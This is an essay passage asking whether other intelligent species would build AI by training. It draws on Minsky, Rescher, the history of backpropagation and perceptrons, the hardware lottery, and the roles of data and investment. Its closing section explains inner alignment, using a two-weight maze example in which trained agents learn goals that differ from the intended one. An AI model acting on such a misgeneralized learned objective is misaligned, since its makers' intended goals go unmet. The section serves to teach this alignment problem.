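One of Minsky's arguments was about economics. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and managing them is very hard without certain ideas, such as the idea of an object. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features, so a creature that treated every scene as a single whole would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience. Grouping features into objects lets it recognize things it has seen before. For reasons like this, Minsky expected aliens to have the ideas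 of objects, causes and goals.

His other argument was the sparseness principle, which holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. The number of small sets of rules is limited, and each has a large, rigid set of consequences. Changing one consequence slightly therefore usually requires a completely different and much more complicated set of rules. Anyone who searches through simple ideas will find the same few useful ones, and no close variants of them.

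Minsky based this partly on an experiment with Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed possible tables one by one and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. Minsky concluded that any other way of counting must be so complicated that a mind would find the ordinary way many times before finding another.

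Trying to alter arithmetic shows the same rigidity. Suppose you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once you have made everything else consistent, you have only renamed the numbers. If you instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 has to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it doesn't work for ordinary counting.

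A few thousand machines is a small sample, though. By one common convention, there are 64 Turing machines with one internal state and two symbols, 20,736 with two states, and about 17 million with three. Simplicity also depends on the parts you start with. Lengthening a string is easy for a machine that has a tape, but a mind made of something else might find another operation easier. Other species would probably still find arithmetic, because it is hard to see how they could build general-purpose computers without something equivalent to it.

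### From counting to gradients

Minsky worked out his argument only for arithmetic. He suspected that it also held for ideas about objects, causes and goals, but he expected it to fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. He also warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us, but some aliens might find it astonishing.

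One of Minsky's own guesses shows how hard it is to tell which ideas have no alternatives. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, a theory of how to reach a goal by replacing each difficulty with smaller ones. Minsky found it hard to imagine intelligence evolving without this idea, and he saw no equally powerful alternative coming. The year after Minsky wrote this, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Minsky may still have been right about what minds contain, since a trained network can learn to break problems into smaller ones, but people didn't get capable machines by programming that idea into them.

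To extend his argument to gradient descent, we would need to show that the method is simple and that nothing equally simple does the same job. Gradient descent is fairly simple for anyone who knows calculus. Backpropagation is mostly the chain rule, which gives the effect of a change that passes through several steps.

The economic argument is a better reason than sparseness to expect other species to find the same ideas. To learn which way to adjust each of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights, you could nudge one weight, run the model again to see whether the error fell, and repeat this for every other weight. A single round of adjustments would take about 405 billion runs. Backpropagation gets the same information with roughly the computation of three runs. Any species that adjusts large numbers of continuous quantities could save computation in the same way, and the saving grows with the size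 of the system.

But gradient descent has alternatives. Random changes followed by selection also work, though they take much more computation. Brains learn too, and neuroscientists disagree about whether they do anything like backpropagation. So gradient descent looks less like one of Minsky's islands than counting does. This matters less for whether other species would reach artificial intelligence through training, because a species that found another way to adjust its systems automatically would still be training them.

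### Creatures with other questions

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, published in the same 1985 book as Minsky's essay, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued against this kind of convergence. He held that science comes from an interaction between nature and the creatures studying it, so it depends partly on their bodies and culture.

In *The Realm of Facts*, Rescher (2020) suggests that jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects might have an arithmetic that compares amounts but never counts, and a geometry that deals with how things connect but ignores size and shape. Porpoises might develop sophisticated hydrodynamics but no crystallography, and creatures like moles might never think of optics. Concepts could differ too, just as ancient doctors explained disease by humors and modern ones explain it by bacteria, with neither account being a version of the other.

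Rescher argues that different species don't share the same problems, so living in one universe with one set of laws need not lead them to the same solutions. A botanist, a painter and a woodcarver can look at the same piece of driftwood and notice completely different things because they are asking different questions. Species that asked the same question about nature would get the same answer, but the laws of nature don't determine which questions they ask.

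Rescher's argument is persuasive about science in general, but the question here is only about species that can build general-purpose computers. That rules out many of his stranger creatures, perhaps including the jellyfish. The rest must be able to represent symbols exactly and manufacture complicated devices.

Training also depends less on a species' particular science than most theories do. A porpoise engineer with no concept of a crystal could train a network on water currents by the same procedure that people use for text. The procedure needs examples and a score, and it works even if the engineer lacks the right concepts for the subject.

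Rescher's examples raise a different problem for the view that other species would also arrive at training. He imagines a civilization that puts all its effort into analysing how agents interact with one another. Such a species might understand minds much better than we do by the time it builds fast computers, so it might be able to design a mind instead of training one. Training attracted humans because we lacked that understanding.

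### What a species wants from its machines

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram questions the idea of technology itself. He describes technology as the harnessing of things in the world for some purpose, but purposes change. People knew about magnetic rocks before they had any use for magnetism, and later used it in compasses, motors and computer memory. A treadmill would be hard to explain to someone from a few centuries ago.

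Wolfram also holds that sophisticated computation is everywhere. By his principle of computational equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple computes in as sophisticated a way as a human brain does. Examples include storms and many very short programs. This can be reconciled with Minsky's experiment, in which nearly every simple machine was useless, because Minsky was looking for machines that did something he recognized. Wolfram would say that nobody has found a purpose for most of the others yet.

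If he is right, another species might get what it wants from computations that we would not think of as minds. But the principle is his own conjecture, and it does not cover whether a computation is useful. A storm may compute as much as a brain, but we can't use it to plan a harvest. Good predictions make most goals we can imagine a living thing having easier to achieve, so even very different species have a reason to want systems that predict.

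Wolfram and others have found useful programs by listing large numbers of simple ones and keeping those that met some test. This is close to training, although it doesn't adjust any weights, and it too can produce programs that work but that nobody can explain. One example is Rule 30, a tiny program that turns a row of black and white cells into a complicated pattern. It is a good source of numbers that look random, even though people don't understand some fairly basic things about it.

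People have also long built things without being able to explain why they work. The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner point out in Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?* that people had technology for thousands of years before modern science. Egyptian builders, for example, built the pyramids with skills that came from practice, accident and memory. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that alien technology might also develop independently of theory. Such a species would probably find training natural and might never try to design a mind.

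### Inventions that several people made

Some evidence on whether inventors converge comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the standard examples, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). For more recent examples, the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

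The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in the early 1960s. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had four to nine. Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries appear to have one discoverer only because rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. He also noted that many people had independently arrived at the theory of multiple discovery.

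"Inevitable" is probably too strong, however, because such lists leave out ideas that only one person had and ideas that nobody had. The psychologist Dean Simonton later showed that chance could produce similar counts. If people find available ideas at random, Merton's ratio of triple to double discoveries implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers per idea, and over 40% of the ideas available at a given time would have had no discoverer.

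Researchers working on quite different problems discovered backpropagation independently. In the early 1960s, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson developed its main calculation to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa published a general version in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in computer programs. Paul Werbos, who was interested in forecasting in the social sciences, described it in his 1974 thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it in the 1980s, at about the same time as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

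The people who found backpropagation had all learned the chain rule in the notation of European calculus, and all had digital computers of the same basic kind. Their repeated discoveries therefore don't help us choose between the hypothesis that every species with computers finds backpropagation and the hypothesis that only species with a calculus like ours find it, and just 1 in 100 has one. Under either hypothesis, we would expect well-trained people on Earth to find it repeatedly. The discoveries do count against a third hypothesis, that backpropagation takes a rare genius even when calculus and computers are available.

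Societies that had little or no contact with each other are better evidence. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that technologies on different continents followed much the same order in ancient times, when news crossed between them slowly or not at all. The Maya, who had no known contact with Babylonia or India, also used place-value notation with a zero, as Minsky would predict. But this evidence is limited, because no isolated society got as far as computers before contact with the others, and all of them had human brains.

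### Natural selection as an earlier search

We have to go back to natural selection for a case that doesn't depend on human culture. It is also a search, and it also produced minds that nobody can read. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) treats natural selection as a learning process in the same sense as machine learning, because it takes in information about environments and stores it in genes.

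Natural selection and gradient descent work quite differently, yet both produced capable systems that are hard to understand. A likely reason is that both keep whatever performs well, regardless of how easy it is to understand. So the opacity probably comes from search in general rather than from backpropagation in particular. If so, a species that trained its machines by a method unknown to us should expect much the same difficulty, unless it rewarded systems that were easy to understand or was better than we are at reading the results.

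The case is weaker as evidence about what engineers would choose, because natural selection has no foresight, whereas engineers can at least try to design a mind from a plan.

Evolution's search would also take an enormous amount of computation to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. (Multiplying out their inputs seems to give about 10^34 at the low end, which strengthens their point.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap without a much more efficient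 search, and that nobody knew whether such a search would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

A year at 10^31 operations a second comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations, some eight trillion times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. This is only a hint of how much computation training can save, because Llama was far from matching people at everything and learned from text written by people whose brains natural selection had already produced. Even so, training took far less computation than repeating evolution would, so a species wouldn't need anything like evolution's resources to make training work.

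### What our own evolution can prove

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers drew a stronger conclusion from evolution. They argued that since a blind process produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10^1000, everyone who exists to think about the question lives on a planet where it did.

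How much this observation selection effect matters depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. You then have to estimate the probability that the coin landed heads.

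Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. So after seeing that your room is one of the first ten, you should be about 99% sure of heads.

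Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The number then favors heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds at 50-50.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that we evolved is by itself no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats it as extremely strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more people in our position. This multiplies the odds in favor of easy evolution by about 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favored hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard.

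Many people would take this as a reason to reject SIA. The same reasoning makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, if you gave the idea any probability to begin with. SIA also doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because intelligence would then usually appear early in a planet's life, and we appeared late.

This dispute matters much less for the question of which route a species takes to AI. Suppose there are *N* technological species and a share *p* of them train their AI. Under SSA, with technological species as the reference class, the chance that a random one trains its AI is *p*. Under SIA, we weight each possibility by the number of species in our position, which is *N* times *p*. As long as *N* doesn't depend on *p*, both rules multiply the prior weight on each value of *p* by *p*, as in the single fair draw from the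 urn. So someone unsure whether to use SSA or SIA can still make the same modest update toward training being common.

### Octopuses, crows and five locks

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from things that did not have to happen for us to exist. The separate evolution of other clever animals is one example, because observers are only guaranteed to find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, in their own ancestors.

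On Earth, distantly related species separately evolved some of the same mental abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from the first simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

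This evidence has gaps. Octopus brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to do other jobs. And as with Lineweaver's eyes, the separate inventions had a shared starting point. All of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the neurons could have been the lucky part. (Some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would make that less likely.)

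In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. It may be a hard step up from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we would find in our past however rare it is, because observers like us evolve only on planets where it appeared. No other living species has reached our level, but that is weak evidence of a hard step, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

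The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our own appearance that intelligence is rare. A scientific civilization took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, out of perhaps 5.5 billion in which the planet can support life. There is no obvious reason why the typical wait should match how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier, so Carter concluded that it is probably much longer than planets stay habitable.

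But the same timing limits how many unlikely steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson explains this with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the easiest would take a hundredth of an hour and the hardest 100 hours, and you hear only about attempts that succeed. In a typical success, the last three locks might take 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and you couldn't tell which should have taken one hour and which a hundred. The hard locks all seem to take about equally long, and about the same amount of time is left at the end.

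Earth has roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left, so by this reasoning its hard steps should have come about a billion years apart, which leaves room for only a few. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. If 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, and there are seven hard steps, then 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With fifty steps, about 1 in 70,000 would. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

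If a poor design for a nervous system usually appears first and takes over every niche, most planets could get stuck. The model can't be used to detect this, because it would not affect the timing of the few planets that succeed.

The evidence from animals and from timing suggests that once a planet has neurons, search can get most of the way to human intelligence without extreme luck. This is some reason to think that search would also work for engineers elsewhere, but not that they would prefer it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that evolution's success doesn't make its method the only one or the easiest.

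### A favoured method and an accidental path

In a December 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues come closest to directly answering whether other species would find gradient-based learning. They suggest that once a species has abstract mathematics and formal computation, the step to programmable computers and gradient-based learning "may also be dynamically favoured". Their reason, which is Minsky's economic argument applied to training, is that these are efficient ways to search enormous spaces with limited resources.

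They offer it as a way of looking at cosmic history, without a model that could give a probability. They use "gradient-like" very broadly, to cover natural selection and learning in brains as well as backpropagation, so some of the convergence comes from the definition. Their reason is still a good one, since the efficiency of computing gradients doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans.

They are much less confident about the particular path Earth took. They list things that might have gone differently, including carbon chemistry, the evolution of one line of primates, the industrial revolution, semiconductors, backpropagation itself, and the economic arrangements that made large-scale computing worth paying for. They think many such paths could lead to the same broad kind of learning system, but they leave open how typical that kind is. Some items on the list may be harder to replace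 than others. A species could presumably build computers from something other than silicon, but if nobody had a reason to pay for a great many of them, it might understand gradients and still never train anything large.

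## Which parts of Earth's path were local accidents

Any history told in enough detail will contain accidents like those Singh and colleagues list. These accidents matter for other species only if they changed the order in which the routes arrived. Without a given accident, training might simply have come later, or people might first have designed a mind, copied one or improved their own minds. A delay of thirty years would change the order only if another route was less than thirty years behind.

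### The setback of 1969

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began building perceptrons, machines that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of their connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections can't do some very easy things, such as output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a perceptron outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If each input alone is enough to pass a positive threshold, both together also pass it, so the machine outputs "yes" when both are on, though it should output "no".

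Researchers knew at the time that a second layer fixes this, but they had no good way to train several layers. Engineers working on flight paths already had the main calculation needed for this training. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be a dead end, and many readers took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

This story involved plenty of bad luck. Rosenblatt had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War and never got a security clearance, at a time when the military paid for most AI research. His main funder, the US Navy's research office, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could give millions. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, in which one of two sisters grows jealous over Lord DARPA's money and sends two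 huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* probably gets too much credit for the decline of neural network research. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had already left the field in 1966, when its funding ran out, and the engineer Bernard Widrow had by then moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Marshall Yovits, who had handled the Navy's grants to the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, later said that more money would not have helped much because nobody could yet build the hardware.

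Readers of Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argued about whether Yovits's point holds. One of them considered TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that learned backgammon with a small neural network. People could have trained a good backgammon player like this in 1970, if they were willing to give it one of the best computers in the world for more than three weeks. Training TD-Gammon took about 20 trillion operations, and the fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, managed roughly ten million a second in practice and cost about $5 million. The reader reckoned that $10,000 of 1970 hardware could have done the training in about a day, but he assumed that a dollar bought a million operations a second, which is far below the real price.

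Another reader, a computer engineer, explained that neural networks suited early hardware badly because they have to fetch every weight each time they produce an output. An ordinary program instead reuses one small circuit over and over, and the first Intel microprocessor, in 1971, needed only 2,300 transistors.

The setback therefore probably delayed training by some years, though by less than the full gap between 1969 and the revival of the 1980s. It also gave hand-built AI a long head start. AI as a whole kept growing. Membership of the main computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh. Most of those people worked on programs made of explicit symbols and rules. They had the field's money and prestige for about two decades but didn't reach general intelligence first. This is some evidence that training didn't win just through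 early luck, although a few thousand people is a small effort compared with what companies later put into training.

AI would probably have moved from hand-built systems to learning from data even if nobody had revived neural networks, perhaps with models that people found easier to read. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that neural networks did not at first drive the field's shift toward probabilistic methods.

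### Chips made for games

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. For decades the available hardware suited them poorly, and they succeeded after researchers began training them on graphics processors, which were originally developed for video games.

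A video game has to compute the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, so graphics chips (GPUs) do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network is similar work, because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers.

The result that convinced most researchers came in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights. The team trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards sold to gamers, using 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. On test images from a 2010 contest, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five guesses were all wrong 17% of the time. In the 2012 contest, the top-five error rate was 15.3% for a variant of the network and 26.2% for the runner-up.

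At the same time, Google was training even larger networks without graphics chips. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described software for spreading the work over tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reported the best-known experiment, in which a network learned from unlabelled images for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. Parts of the network came to respond to faces, though nobody had told it which images contained them.

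Hooker compares those 16,000 cores with a repeat of the experiment a year later, which she says used two processor cores and four GPUs. The repeat, reported in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), actually used three servers, each with four GPUs and two four-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 cores. Hooker's figures seem to describe one server, with each processor counted as a core. Even so, the number of machines fell from 1,000 to three. The best face detector in the new network was right 88% of the time on a test where guessing would score 65%.

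Without video games, training would have come later. If the chips accounted for the whole difference between 1,000 machines and three, and the price of computation halved every two years, ordinary processors would have needed about 17 years to catch up. That is probably an overestimate, because a server with four GPUs costs more than an ordinary machine, and weather forecasters, film studios and armies also want fast parallel arithmetic and could have paid for similar chips. Google was also willing to pay for the 1,000 machines. This delay alone seems unlikely to have let another route to artificial intelligence arrive first.

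Coates and colleagues also found that more hardware doesn't automatically help. Their second network, trained on 16 servers, had 11 billion weights instead of 1.8 billion but was slightly worse at recognizing faces and cats. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### How early choices make rivals expensive

Hardware could matter more than this if it kept people from ever finding a better method. Suppose that in 2012 somebody had an idea for readable AI that would have overtaken neural networks after ten years of work. The people developing it would have started with unsuitable chips, little ready-made software and few colleagues who knew how to make it work well. Each year of progress on neural networks would have made the new idea look worse by comparison. Hooker argues that specialized chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path of research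 ideas".

The history of neural networks shows signs of this. When Coates and colleagues first ran their network on GPUs, it reached less than a third of the chips' top speed. They fixed this by changing the network, grouping its neurons into blocks so that the work became the kind of multiplication GPUs do well. *Computer Architecture Today*, a blog for hardware researchers, warns that people may not notice the hardware lottery until they badly need a different kind of machine and find that nobody has been developing it.

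Methods that researchers have more experience with also have an advantage in later comparisons. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs and allow that careful tuning might narrow the transformers' lead. The field took years to work out how to scale transformers and has not put the same effort into LSTMs.

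This is a good argument about which kind of neural network wins, but most of the alternatives people name would also have been trained. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which produces a whole passage in rough form and then refines it. A species that used text diffusion would still have a trained system that it couldn't fully read.

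From the 1950s until the 2000s, nearly every computer was also better suited to running hand-written programs than to training networks. If cheap early hardware could lock in a route to AI, it should have locked in hand-written programs.

Training can also use almost any hardware that does arithmetic at low cost. Google used ordinary processors, and in 1962 a learning machine called MINOS II stored its weights in magnetic cores. *Compute Governance: The Role of Commodity Hardware* describes a method called SLIDE, which trained one network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core processor than on a specialized AI chip. That network recommended products, a task in which only a few of the numbers matter at any moment, and GPUs are bad at that kind of work. Researchers can also influence the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available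 yet, partly to create a market for it.

The hardware lottery probably had a large effect on the design of neural networks but little effect on whether people built AI by training it. The main exception would be a method that produces readable systems but needed hardware nobody built. Searching through readable programs might be an example, because programs branch in different directions and GPUs handle that badly. Nobody knows whether such a method would have worked on the right hardware.

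### Ideas that only look good on big computers

Hardware also matters because the value of some ideas is apparent only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without various improvements from the past decade and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor regardless of network size.

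Moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the computation needed to reach one level of loss by a factor of about 8, and to reach a lower level by a factor of 29. Extrapolating from these results gives an estimated factor of 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. Together with better proportions of data to weights, the move to transformers accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest network tested had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolated factors could be very inaccurate.

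Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations rather than hours, so these gains don't come from transformers suiting GPUs. But a researcher with small computers would have seen only a modest improvement and might not have pursued it. They conclude that limits on computing could make good methods harder to discover as well as to use. They also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

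So a species without cheap parallel chips might suffer two delays, one in affording large systems and another in learning which systems to build.

### A library that strangers could copy

Most of the people whose writing was used to train models like Llama 3.1 wrote it for reasons unrelated to AI and put it where anyone's computer could copy it. Another species might write a great deal but keep it private, or treat copying it as theft.

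The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of what the web was worth. Suppose a species had 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, or ten billion tokens. The data term alone would then be 410.7 / (10^10)^0.28, or about 0.65. Even a model of unlimited size could not get its loss below 1.69 + 0.65 = 2.34. By the same formula, a model with just 1.5 billion weights reaches that loss if it has 100 billion tokens to learn from. (The formula assumes that the model reads each passage once. Rereading helps for a while, and other species' writing might be easier or harder to predict.)

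Having a web at all seems to matter much more than which one we ended up with. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which models' learning efficiency varied by at most a factor of three across most past collections of web text.

AI systems can learn from data other than text. AlphaZero mastered chess without any human games, and a Google network learned to detect faces from unlabelled images. A system can also learn by predicting the next moment of a video, and cameras can record video for years without anyone writing anything down. But text is an unusually concentrated source of information, because people have already picked out what matters and put it into words. No one has yet trained a system as broadly capable as today's language models without text.

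By the test used here, the web was a more important accident than games were. Without the web, training would probably still have produced systems that play games, recognize images and control robots well, but general abilities would probably have come much later. We don't know how much later, so another route to artificial intelligence could have come first.

### Money that arrived in instalments

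A $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 workshop that founded the field of AI, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). An article in Technology's Stories describes ARPA as the main funder of AI research during the field's first two booms. Private companies have funded most of the current boom, on a much larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The price of computation seems to have fallen by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the growth must have come from higher spending. Ten years of 4.1-fold growth multiplies computation by about 1.3 million. If spending had stayed flat, falling prices would have taken about 35 years to produce the same increase.

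That is a delay of 25 years from a single decade of investment. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would also have slowed the discovery of better methods. Another route to AI could have overtaken training in that time, if one was close.

Investment may have affected the order in another way. A trained system is useful long before it is as clever as a person. Companies can sell a mediocre translator, then a decent coding assistant, and use the income and excitement to fund the next model. A half-finished brain emulation is worth very little to a customer. Investors who want returns within a few years will therefore tend to choose training, even if another method would be better in the long run. A species that paid for research out of taxes, or as a religious duty, might not have this preference.

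### Five imagined species

This comparison is entirely conjecture. Each species differs from humanity in only one trait, and the aim is to see which route to artificial intelligence that trait would favor.

**A species with no large written record.** Such a species might communicate by scent, or remember so well that only its engineers need writing. It would probably be less likely to reach AI through training, because its machines would have to learn from sensors, simulations and rewards. They would also learn less about what their makers value. The likelihood of brain emulation would increase the most, since the information it needs is in brains. Careful design is less promising than one might expect, because a theory of the mind is hard to build up across generations without writing.

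A species' neuroscience might run ahead of its computing, perhaps because its members have transparent skulls or nerve cells large enough to study with simple tools. It might then have a complete map of a brain by the time its computers could run one, which would make emulation more likely. Self-enhancement would probably become more likely even earlier, as it may not need powerful computers. But knowledge of brains would also help training, and could lead to better neural networks sooner. Rosenblatt wired his perceptrons at random partly because he believed that eyes connect to brains that way, and the first of the papers that changed this picture came out only in 1959. Later networks that recognized faces borrowed part of their structure from the visual system of cats, as those papers described it.

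Long lives would help a species design AI carefully. Turing's project of sixty programmers working for fifty years would be fairly ordinary if people lived for a thousand years, and individuals who expect to live with the results for centuries have more reason to insist on understanding what they build. But someone with a 900-year career would also see computers become millions of times cheaper, and could hardly miss Sutton's lesson. The advantage for design may therefore be small, unless the field's leaders also stay in their jobs for centuries and keep their original views.

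Companies and countries on Earth hurry to build AI partly because they expect a rival to go ahead anyway. A species that could make and keep agreements could refuse opaque systems and spend a few centuries on design, emulation or self-enhancement. It could also pool all its chips to train an enormous system. Coordination helps whichever route the species prefers, so it favors design only if the species sees opacity as a serious danger. A species that all agreed might also have nobody left to work on the ideas it rejected. In the 1960s, ARPA backed symbolic AI and not neural networks, and neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them without much support.

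**A shortage of energy or chips** would hurt training more than the other routes to AI, because training on the human scale uses a great deal of both. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more efficient at very small computing budgets, compared with thousands of times at the largest ones. A species with little computing power would therefore gain little from its research and have little reason to build more computers. Emulation would probably suffer as well. Self-enhancement would become relatively more attractive because it depends more on biology than on data centres. So would small, hand-written programs of the kind that already control engines and aircraft. But scarcity might only delay training. A human brain learns on about 20 watts, so physics allows learning with very little energy, and a species short of energy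 would have a strong reason to find out how.

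## How hard it is to set the goals of a trained system

Any of these species could train a machine that scores well, but they could not tell from the score what goals the machine has, if any.

Training scores a system only on its behaviour, so goals that produce the same behaviour in every training example get the same score, even if they would lead to very different behaviour in other situations.

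### Two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call the standard that training uses to choose among possible systems the *base objective*. In their maze example, a system scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A learned optimizer also has its own standard for choosing among possible actions, which they call the *mesa-objective*. A plainer name is "learned objective". Programmers write only the base objective. The learned objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well. Once training ends, the system acts on the learned objective, and the base objective no longer influences it.

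Alignment can be divided into two problems. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective, the scoring rule used in training, matches what the makers intended, and *inner alignment* means that the objective the system learns matches the base objective. A species could write a perfect scoring rule and still produce a system that learns a different objective.

An example with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose an agent in a maze gives every object a score and walks to the object with the highest one. The score is *w*₁ if the object is a door, plus *w*₂ if it is red. In training, every door is red and nothing else is, and the right score for a red door is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. Because the two inputs always occur together, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it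 was when training started.

| Starting weights | Trained weights | Score for a blue door | Score for a red vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three agents have perfect training records. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the first agent has no preference, the second goes to the door, and the third goes to the vase. Training them on a million more red doors would not change this, but adding a single blue door to the training data would fix all three, because only the weights 1 and 0 would then fit.

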